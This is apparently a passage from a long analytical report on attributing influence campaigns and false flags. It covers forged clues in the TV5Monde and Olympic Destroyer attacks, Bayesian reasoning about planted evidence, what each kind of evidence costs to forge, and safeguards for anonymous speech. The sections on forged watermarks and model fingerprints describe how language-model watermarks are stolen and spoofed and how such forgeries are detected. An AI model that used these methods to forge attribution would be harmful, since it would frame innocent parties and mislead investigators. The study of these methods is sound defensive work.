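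The French magazine L'Express later reported that investigators had linked the attack to APT28, a hacking group thought to operate with the Kremlin's approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde* gives two of their reasons: someone had typed the code in Cyrillic, and during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg. The security companies Trend Micro and FireEye supported the finding.

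The Cyrillic keyboard and Moscow working hours are almost as easy to fake as a Facebook post, since anyone can switch keyboards and keep those hours. These clues were more convincing than the CyberCaliphate messages mainly because the attackers had displayed the messages and seemed to have left the clues by accident, but a forger can also plant clues that look accidental.

The French government itself took ten years to blame the sabotage on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It did so in April 2025, in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). This was the first time France had accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence, according to Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services* (2025).

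### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

On February 9, 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Reporters lost their Wi-Fi, and spectators couldn't print their tickets. Within days, research teams had found features in the malware, called Olympic Destroyer, that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research team, examined several of them:

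| Clue in the malware | Whom it suggested | Why it wasn't proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A file name like one from an earlier bank attack | Lazarus, a North Korean group | Researchers had published the earlier name |
| A routine that wipes only the start of large files | Lazarus | Researchers had published that too |
| 18.5 percent of its code in common with a password-stealing tool | APT3, a Chinese group | The tool came from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
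| A function for making encryption keys | APT10, another Chinese group | Code can be copied, though only APT10 was known to have used this function |
| Its way of spreading and of passing on stolen passwords | The makers of NotPetya, malware from 2017 | It relied partly on standard Windows tools |

Talos concluded that the malware alone couldn't identify the culprit. It also warned that a false attribution helps the real attacker, who can cite the mistake when denying a later, correct accusation.

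The security company Kaspersky then found a much stronger clue. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called a Rich header, of which tools built each part of a program. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was a "100% match" with known Lazarus files and had no overlap with any other file Kaspersky knew, as Security Affairs reported. But Lazarus had no obvious motive, and what investigators saw at a compromised site in South Korea didn't fit its usual methods, so Kaspersky checked the header by hand. Securelist, the company's research site, explains how the forgery came apart:

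1. The header described a program built with an old toolset, Visual Studio 6.
2. The program referred to a Windows file that didn't exist in the days of Visual Studio 6. It also contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
3. Kaspersky built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, and its header was completely different. Someone must have copied the Lazarus header into the malware.
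4. Another version of the wiping component had a genuine header. Its timestamp showed that the attackers had built it shortly after the attack began, probably in a hurry, and had apparently forgotten to add the fake.

Exposing the forgery didn't reveal who was behind it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company that both accept bitcoin, a pattern previously seen with Sofacy, also known as APT28. The infrastructure correctly suggested Russia but the wrong Russian group, since in October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455, which researchers track as Sandworm.

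The charges summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) are accusations, not a verdict. They name two officers as developers of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. If that is right, the resemblance to NotPetya was genuine, but Talos could not distinguish it from the planted clues in 2018. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment also alleges that the attackers designed the code to look like Lazarus's.

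### Americans posing as Russians in Alabama

In the 2017 Alabama Senate race, the Republican Roy Moore suddenly gained thousands of Russian-looking followers on Twitter, and news outlets reported it. A year later, the New York Times obtained an internal report by a group of Democratic technology experts who took credit for the episode and called it an "elaborate 'false flag' operation". Doug Jones, who had beaten Moore by about 22,000 votes, attached the press investigations to a letter asking the Federal Election Commission to investigate (Jones, 2019). There is no evidence that Jones knew of the project.

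The group spent $100,000 in a race that cost about $51 million, so it probably didn't decide the result. It isn't certain that the group was behind the followers, and it didn't say in its report whether it bought the accounts. Jonathon Morgan, a participant whose company had just written a report on Russian disinformation for the Senate, said the ruse "does not ring a bell". Operators exaggerate to their funders, as the Dark Clark team did.

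The public learned of the project from a leaked document and people who knew about it, not from an analysis of the accounts. The Times also traced the funding from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman through an organisation called American Engagement Technologies. Hoffman apologised and said he hadn't known what the project was doing. The payments therefore identified its funder but not who had approved the deception.

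A separate group of Democrats also spent $100,000, on Facebook pages where they posed as Moore supporters who wanted to ban alcohol. The group hoped to scare business-minded Republicans away from Moore. One participant, Matt Osborne, spoke openly to the Times about the effort.

### How much a planted clue is worth

All three cases began with clues that would have been good evidence if nobody had copied them. Bayes' rule shows how much the possibility of copying matters. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a known group ran the tap-water campaign, and then find an odd phrase that appears in 60 percent of that group's campaigns and 2 percent of everyone else's.

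In 1,000 such cases, the group would be responsible for 200, and 120 of those would contain the phrase. Others would be responsible for the remaining 800, and 16 of those would contain it. If a case contains the phrase, the chance that the group is responsible is therefore 120 / (120 + 16), or 88 percent.

Suppose that other operators plant the phrase in a fifth of their campaigns, or 160 of the 800. About 13 of the remaining 640 contain it by chance, making 173 in total. The probability that a campaign containing the phrase is the group's then falls to 120 / (120 + 173), or 41 percent. The phrase is still as common in the group's own campaigns, but it has lost most of its value as evidence because other operators copy it.

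A second copied clue can make attribution less reliable. Suppose that another phrase has the same frequencies as the first and appears independently of it, except that forgers always plant both. The group uses both phrases in only 36 percent of its campaigns, whereas every forgery contains both. An investigator who found both phrases and ignored forgery would be almost certain that the group was responsible, but the true probability would be lower than with one phrase.

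A clue that is rarer but harder to forge can be more useful. Suppose a certain kind of payment record appears in only 10 percent of the group's campaigns and 0.5 percent of others', and forgers fake it in 1 percent of others' campaigns.

| Evidence found | Group's probability if nobody forges it | Group's probability with forgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One phrase | 88% | 41% |
| Both phrases | 99.6% | 31% |
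| Payment record | 83% | 63% |

These rates are invented, and a fifth is probably far too high for influence campaigns in general. But investigators should consider the campaigns in which someone had a reason to frame this particular group, where the rate could be much higher. They should also ask how easily someone could have copied the clue.

Publishing a clue makes it easier to copy. Anthropic's lists of domains and behavioural signatures help other companies find the same operators, but forgers can also use them to learn what to imitate. Keeping clues secret is only a partial answer, because attackers can forge kinds of evidence that nobody has yet used for attribution. Kaspersky believed this was true of the forged evidence it found.

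### What each kind of evidence costs to forge

| Evidence | Cost to forge | Who could do it | What might reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language and style | Very low | Anyone with a language model | Slips over many posts; details a real member of the group would know |
| Model fingerprint | Low when the forger can use the same model | Any customer or downloader of that model | Habits that instructions don't change, if another model is imitating it |
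| Watermark | Low when the vendor's own model writes the text; moderate without it | Any customer; someone with samples and technical skill | The vendor's records; statistical traces |
| Agent identifier | Low if a thief has the key; very high if the key is safe | A thief, a dishonest issuer or a willing lender | Unfamiliar logins; the owner's testimony |
| Infrastructure | Low for a rented server; high for a server the suspect already controls | Any customer; a skilled intruder | The provider's records; a history that doesn't fit |
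| Vendor account | Low for a false name; higher for a convincing work history | Anyone who can open or steal an account | Activity that begins just before the campaign |
| Payments | Low for an anonymous transfer; high for one from the suspect's bank account | Anyone; an insider or thief | The bank's records and the suspect's own accounts |

In most of these rows, forgery becomes much harder once the forger needs something that another party controls. An agent could spend an afternoon writing a year's worth of fake office conversations that name a foreign ministry, but the vendor's timestamps would show that they were all written that afternoon. To leave a convincing history, the forger would have to start a year early and keep paying for the account. A bank transfer is even harder to fake, because both banks record it and the supposed payer can produce its own statements.

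A forger can avoid this problem by stealing, because an intruder who takes over a suspect's server also gets its real history. The stolen AI access key in Anthropic's criminal case had a similar effect, although Anthropic doesn't suggest that the thieves wanted to frame the key's owner. Investigators should therefore ask who controlled an account on the day in question, as well as whose name is on it.

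Model fingerprints can be hard to fake with a different model, since Zhao and colleagues identified nearly all the disguised agents they tested from the agents' repair habits. But a forger who wants to implicate Chinese operators can use a real Chinese model, because DeepSeek's is free to download. Investigators can also be misled without any forgery. IntelEye, an Israeli firm, used DeepSeek to run its accounts, and an investigator who assumed that the operator came from the same country as the model would have blamed China.

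### Forged watermarks

A watermark is useful for attribution only if outsiders can't produce it without the key. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), by Jovanović and colleagues, found that outsiders could forge one. In tests on a green-list watermark that researchers had thought safe from forgery, more than 80 percent of the forged texts were good quality and passed as genuine. Another version of the watermark was harder to forge.

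Later work has made forgery look more practical. *RLSpoofer* (2026) tested five attacking models against six watermarks and found serious weaknesses, with an attack that needs relatively few samples. *MarkSec* (2026) compared forgery methods under the same conditions and found that which one worked best depended on the watermark, the attacker's resources and how good the forged text had to be. No single forgery rate therefore applies to the watermarks now in use.

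Forged text can contain traces of its own. In the forgeries that Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, studied, the forger had learned the pattern from a limited sample of watermarked text. The forger is therefore better at choosing green words in phrases that were common in the sample. The vendor's own program knows every green list, so a genuine watermark has no such bias. The vendor can measure the correlation S between a token's being green and the familiarity of the phrase it appears in, then calculate

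Z = S × √T

where T is the number of tokens. In the simplest case, genuine text gives a Z between −2 and 2 about 95 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.1 gives a Z of only 2 in a 400-token article, but 5 in 2,500 tokens. The vendor can pool several texts from the same source to reach that length. It sometimes needs a correction, because common phrases also leave a model less choice of words, so Gloaguen and colleagues compare the suspicious text with a new one that the vendor's model writes from the same opening.

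This test doesn't work if someone has stolen the key. It also isn't designed for a much simpler deception, editing text that the vendor's model wrote. Suppose a 400-token article about water filters has 200 green tokens and a z-score of 11.5. If someone adds a 20-token sentence claiming that the tap water has poisoned children, and five of its tokens are green by chance, z falls only to 11.3. The detector would correctly find the watermark, but a careless reader would blame the vendor's model for the added sentence.

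*DualGuard* (2025) proposes a watermark with two signals. The second helps the detector find where harmful inserted text begins. It's a promising defence, but no vendor is known to use it.

Forging one of today's watermarks can falsely implicate a company or its model, but not a particular customer. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that if a watermark encoded the customer's identity, a forger could use it to incriminate a specific person. The possibility of forgery also means that a guilty vendor or customer could dismiss a genuine watermark as fake. The best way to check whether a watermark is genuine is to search the vendor's stored outputs for the text. A match means the watermark is very probably genuine. If there is no match, the watermark may be forged, someone may have edited the text, or the vendor may have deleted the record.

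### Whether AI helps the forger or the investigator

*AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (Recorded Future, 2026) argues that AI helps the attacker. It predicts that agents will obscure the habits that link an operation to a known group, and cites research suggesting that similar code, working weeks, holidays and language could disappear as clues. Much of this is prediction, and most of it concerns hiding, but attackers who want to frame another group also need to remove traces of their own habits.

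Direct evidence shows that AI makes it easier for operators to pass as someone else. In the campaign that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, operators had an agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of them realised. Another operator, who worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic, approached people in Syria in their own dialect and had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for mistakes, so investigators can no longer assume that fluent Syrian Arabic came from someone who speaks it. Anthropic has also stopped treating technical sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because AI gives lone hackers abilities that once took a team.

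It helps investigators that a false identity has to stay consistent for as long as the campaign lasts. ABC News' *China-linked 'Spamouflage' network mimics Americans online to sway US political debate* describes "Harlan", a supposed army veteran who was 29 and lived in New York, but within a few months was 31 and from Florida. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*, the Burke Institute's website listed experts who had died before the institute existed. The site also contained the "Svetofor" slip.

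Forgers find it harder to avoid revealing mistakes as a campaign grows. If one post in 1,000 contains such a mistake, a campaign of 5,000 posts has a 99.3 percent chance of containing at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is only about 5 percent. An agent that keeps Harlan's age and home state in a memory file wouldn't have made his mistake, and the Mojahedin's agents already had such files. The known mistakes also come from campaigns that investigators caught, so they are weak evidence of how often better forgers make them.

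A slip can be a plant as well. Anyone who wanted to implicate Russia could have written "Svetofor coalition" on a website.

AI probably gives forgers an advantage when the only evidence is text, and that advantage will grow as models make fewer mistakes. It helps much less when a forger needs an old bank account or a server with the right history. Even in text, fluency isn't enough to frame someone, because the planted clues have to agree with everything else the investigator can see. The Lazarus header was a perfect copy, but the deception failed because the rest of the program contradicted it.

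### No confirmed case in an AI-run campaign

There is no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI-run influence campaign framing another party as its originator. The operators in the nine influence cases Anthropic reported hid, invented people or borrowed real identities, but Anthropic doesn't describe any of them as trying to get a rival blamed for the campaign.

Some campaigns came close to a false flag. The campaign linked to UAE officials copied a real Swiss organisation's identity for a front group and published human-rights reports under it. The Russian-speaking operator in Bangui forged documents from the Central African Republic's gendarmerie and defence ministry. He also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but Claude refused. That request was an attempt to incriminate innocent people, though not for the campaign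 itself. In the other cases, the stolen identity seems to have served mainly to make the material believable.

The Dark Clark campaign's Bandera events in Peru come closest to a false flag, because a reader in Poland could easily have mistaken them for the work of Ukraine's supporters. KJZZ reports that a Polish politician responded by suggesting that people who professed support for Bandera be barred from entering the country. The anger was directed at people who had nothing to do with the events. But AI did not run this campaign, since the operators used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. Much of the account also rests on the operators' own reports.

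The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A false flag that worked would be in the public record under the wrong name, and investigators who suspect one may leave the case unattributed. TV5Monde and Olympic Destroyer also suggest that confirmation is slow. Prosecutors took more than two years to charge anyone over the Olympic attack, and the AI-run campaigns of 2026 are only months old.

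## Who should name an originator, on what proof, and whether it is worth doing

Because operators can forge clues, readers of an accusation need to know who is making it, what evidence the accuser saw and what the accuser stands to gain. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, sort evidence by type and source. Technical evidence includes domain registrations and internet addresses. Behavioural evidence covers how accounts post and amplify one another, and contextual evidence covers the content, the politics around it and who benefits. Each type can come from open sources, a company's proprietary data or classified intelligence. Investigators also assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether to publish a name and how to word the accusation.

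Few investigators, if any, see all of this:

| Who attributes | What they can see | What they usually publish | What might bias them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social media platforms | Accounts, connections and private groups on their own service | A conclusion and some examples | Access to markets; a wish to present campaigns as isolated problems |
| Model vendors | Their own customers' accounts, and prompts and outputs if they keep them | Cases they choose to write up | Reputation, since a case shows both their vigilance and their product's misuse |
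| Research groups and journalists | Public posts, company records and leaks | Much of their evidence | Dependence on platforms for access; competition for stories |
| Intelligence services | Intercepts and informants, plus open and company data | A conclusion, if anything | Foreign policy; the need to protect sources |
| Courts | What the parties produce or a judge orders | Judgments with reasons | Little stake in the result, but they hear only the cases someone brings |

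Several reports that name the same culprit may rest on one company's finding. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited another, ten added evidence to an existing one, and four named nobody. Platform data was the most important source, but independent researchers couldn't inspect the technical part of it. Platforms also briefed favoured research teams before removing accounts, and a team that contradicted its platform risked losing that access. Björn Palmertz, who has presented an updated version of their framework, recommends combining different kinds of evidence so that no attribution depends on a single source.

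Governments often reveal even less. The section on influence operations was the most heavily redacted part of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Diplomacy can affect the wording too. In 2020 the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing.

No one of these organisations should therefore do the whole job. Platforms and vendors are best placed to show which accounts belong together, and outside researchers should be able to check their work. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, campaign groups and international bodies that would standardise evidence. For severe cross-border cases, they suggest an impartial international body that could investigate and publish verified reports. Such a body would make accusations more credible, but it would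 still need data from companies and governments. Pamment and Smith doubt that either will ever release much of their most sensitive technical evidence.

### How much proof each step needs

How sure an accuser should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that acting against an innocent party does harm C, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm B. Acting does less harm on average if the probability of guilt is above

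C / (B + C)

If a false accusation and a missed culprit are equally harmful, the threshold for naming an originator is 50 percent confidence. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90 percent. A platform can restore a wrongly banned account on appeal, but a wrongly accused firm may never win back its clients.

In the tap-water finding from the first section, confidence is high for the linked accounts, moderate for the marketing firm and low for the client:

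| Step | What someone has to show | Whether the tap-water evidence is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban the accounts | A breach of the platform's rules, such as fake accounts acting together | Yes, without naming anyone |
| Name the firm | Evidence that can withstand a libel claim, with a stated confidence | Perhaps, if the report says "probably" and explains why |
| Impose sanctions | Solid facts that fit the legal criteria | Not yet |
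| Convict someone | A particular person's guilt of a specific offence, beyond reasonable doubt in many countries | No, because nobody knows who at the firm did what |
| Hold a state responsible | That a state body ran the campaign, or instructed, directed or controlled those who did | No, because the client is unknown |

Pamment and Smith give a similar example, in which a researcher joins a closed online group that mixes vaccine disinformation with genuine health advice. Several accounts lead to a web domain owned by a public relations company, and the company's website reveals a relevant contract. Pamment and Smith rate the technical evidence as high confidence and the behavioural and contextual evidence as medium. The researcher could publish the domain and the contract as facts and present the company's responsibility as a judgement.

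Libel law may require less certainty than fairness does. In England a newspaper can defend an accusation by showing that it is more likely true than not, a standard well below 90 percent certainty. The evidence for sanctions is often secret, but in its 2013 *Kadi* judgment the EU's Court of Justice required a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and held that judges must decide on the material the authorities disclose to them. A government that won't show the court its intelligence may therefore be unable to defend the sanctions.

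Holding a state responsible for a campaign takes more than proof that it sympathised with the campaign or helped to fund it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control over the operations in which they occurred. A general grant from a foreign ministry to the marketing firm wouldn't by itself make the tap-water story the ministry's act, but written instructions to spread the story could. The campaign would also have to break an international obligation, and lawyers disagree about when propaganda does.

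Pamment and Smith criticise undefined terms such as "Kremlin-backed" because they leave an operator's relationship to the government unclear. The Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, wasn't part of the Russian government, although it probably acted on its behalf or on its instructions.

### Official capacity in France, the EU and the United States

France has an official service that can reach a useful finding without identifying the sponsor. It created Viginum in 2021 under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, as IRIS (2026), a French think tank, notes. A hearing record from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, sets out what counts as foreign digital interference:

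- A foreign state or other foreign entity is involved, directly or indirectly.
- The spread is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate.
- The claims are manifestly false or misleading.
- They could harm the nation's fundamental interests.

Viginum concluded that the 2026 campaign against France Unbowed met these criteria. Mediacités' *Déstabilisation électorale à Toulouse* (2026) reports that Viginum described BlackCore as "probably" behind the campaign, but could not establish the company's exact identity with enough confidence and had no evidence of who had commissioned the work. The tap-water story would fall outside Viginum's definition if the firm and its client were both French, however deceptive it was.

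The government released Viginum's report on June 11, 2026, almost three months after the elections. France Unbowed had been demanding it for weeks, according to franceinfo's *Faux sites, accusations trompeuses contre des candidats* (2026). The investigation may have taken that long, but a service that answers to the prime minister will face suspicion whenever it holds evidence about an attack on an opposition party. France has also waited much longer to accuse a state. It did not blame Russian military intelligence for hacking Emmanuel Macron's 2017 campaign until April 2025, about five years after American prosecutors had, according to Digi24's *Franța se teme de un scenariu similar celui din România*.

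At EU level, the EEAS launched a hub in 2025 to turn its analysis into action faster. In the EEAS's figures for that year, X accounted for 88 percent of the recorded content, partly because X's data is easier to obtain than other platforms'.

The United States cut much of its capacity over the same period. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on February 5, 2025, saying this would free resources and reduce the risk of politicised enforcement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation that April. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Clear and Present Danger*. Her office said the centre duplicated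 other work.

The National Security Agency and US Cyber Command had run a joint Election Security Group for every national election since 2020. In late April 2026 their head, General Joshua Rudd, told senators he didn't know that one had been set up for the midterms (Lyngaas, 2026, *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections*). Both agencies said they were continuing their work against foreign election threats by other means. By October, sources described weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

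American officials helped trace the Iranian and Chinese campaigns that the New York Times reported in September 2026, so the government can still investigate. The cuts have probably done more damage to public warnings and to the sharing of evidence with states and companies.

### The case against making attribution the priority

Defenders can often disrupt a campaign without knowing who ordered it. Tseng and colleagues used an AI agent to find more than 30 bot accounts that an earlier investigation of the 2025 Moldovan election had missed. A platform could remove such accounts and, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest, discount fake engagement when it ranks posts or shares advertising revenue. These measures are based on coordination and fake identities, so nobody has to judge whether a political claim is true.

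The public can also prepare for an influence campaign without knowing who originated it. Viginum has published a 25-page guide for French campaign teams and plans weekly bulletins in the final months before the 2027 presidential election, according to UA.News' *Франція готується до кібератак і дезінформації перед виборами 2027*, which relays a Politico report.

Attribution also takes skilled people away from other work, often to trace campaigns that hardly anyone sees. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI may not have changed this, since the EEAS found that much of the AI-generated material in 2025 was poor and attracted little genuine engagement.

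DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research in which conversational AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates, but that result is more relevant to agents that talk with people than to posts that people scroll past.

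Naming a campaign can give it the audience it failed to find. In August 2026, fake news videos attacked Gabriel Attal, a former French prime minister and presidential candidate. AFP's *Présidentielle* (2026) reports that the operators had bought views, and that the research collective Antibot4Navalny estimated each video had only a few hundred genuine ones. Viginum regretted the publicity, saying that the operators wanted above all to flood public debate and overwhelm journalists' capacity to check claims. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust.

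### What a name makes possible

Removing accounts often doesn't stop a campaign for long, and platforms don't always remove them. Pamment and Smith describe an experiment in which NATO researchers bought more than 50,000 fake engagements for €300 and reported them to the platforms. A month later, 80 percent of the accounts involved were still active. If replacements are that cheap, a sponsor can keep buying them until it faces some other consequence for the campaign.

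Sanctions cut off money and services, but they require a target. The EEAS wants to use them, along with police action, against the intermediaries and service providers that campaigns depend on. This takes some attribution, though investigators may need to identify only a hosting company or a hired firm. Firms are probably easier to deter than states because they need banks, clients and a reputation.

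The evidence that naming deters states is weak. By October 2026 Viginum had detected more than 100 operations aimed at the 2027 presidential race, compared with 25 around the 2024 elections, according to AFP's *La présidentielle, cible privilégiée des ingérences étrangères*. Most came from pro-Russian networks, although France had publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for earlier attacks in 2025. These counts don't show whether the accusation had any effect, because Viginum may have become better at detection and there might have been even more operations without it.

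Courts can do more for victims when there is a defendant. One politician targeted in France filed a criminal complaint in May 2026 alleging defamation, digital identity theft and foreign interference, among other offences, according to an Assemblée nationale document. Journal du Net's *Sébastien Lecornu alerte sur des menaces lourdes d'ingérences pour la présidentielle 2027* (2026) reports that the French government also plans emergency court orders for election periods and heavier penalties. An emergency order might remove a false story while its author is still unknown, but a judge can't impose a penalty until someone identifies the offender.

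Naming the originator also makes a public warning more useful. If the town learns only that "bots" spread the tap-water story, people may dismiss real parents as fake. Residents who know that a bottled-water company paid for the story can discount the campaign and still ask for a water test.

For most small campaigns, linking and removing the accounts is probably enough, and investigators can pass their findings to platforms without publicizing them. Attribution deserves more effort when a campaign has reached many people, threatens someone's safety, or comes from a firm with many clients, since exposing that firm could disrupt several campaigns at once.

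### Traceable agents and anonymous speech

A system that traces agents to their operators could expose people who have good reasons to hide. A dissident might use an agent to translate posts or disguise a recognisable writing style, and would lose that protection if every agent had to reveal its operator. Schroeder and colleagues see the same danger in real-name rules and suggest letting people verify themselves but still post anonymously.

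One option is a pseudonymous credential, which works like an ordinary agent identifier except that the operator's name stays encrypted unless a court orders its release. To stop one official from decrypting the name alone, the issuer can divide the key among five bodies and require any three to cooperate.

Suppose each body has a 10 percent chance of giving in to an improper request. A single keyholder would release the name 10 percent of the time, but three or more of the five would do so only 0.9 percent of the time. This assumes that they decide independently, but a repressive government could order all five to cooperate if they were within its borders. Spreading them across several countries would reduce that risk but would also slow legitimate investigations. The issuer's records from the original identity check could also leak.

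A proof of personhood reveals less, showing only that a real person is behind an account and hasn't used the same proof to open another on that platform. IntelEye's agents operated about 1,000 accounts, so under a strict limit of one account per person, the firm would have needed proofs from about 1,000 people. But those proofs wouldn't give an investigator the operator's name.

Verification also has practical problems. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. They propose reverifying people periodically to limit hijacking, but people could still rent out their proofs. If each proof rented for €5 a month, 1,000 would cost €5,000 a month, which many sponsors could afford. The operator would still have to deal with 1,000 people, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

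Whatever the design, courts would need a rule for when to identify an anonymous speaker. Whether an opinion is foreign or unwelcome is a poor test. Some French politicians called it interference when Israel's ambassador said publicly that he hoped anyone but Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the leader of France Unbowed, would win the presidency. But the ambassador hid neither his identity nor his employer, so his remark was not an influence campaign.

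Falsehood is also a risky test for naming someone. Suppose an anonymous resident writes that the town's water is unsafe, and the water company asks a judge for her name. If the judge grants the request because the claim seems false, she could lose her anonymity before anyone has tested the water. Evidence that one operator runs the accounts of thirty supposedly separate residents would be a much better reason to open a credential.
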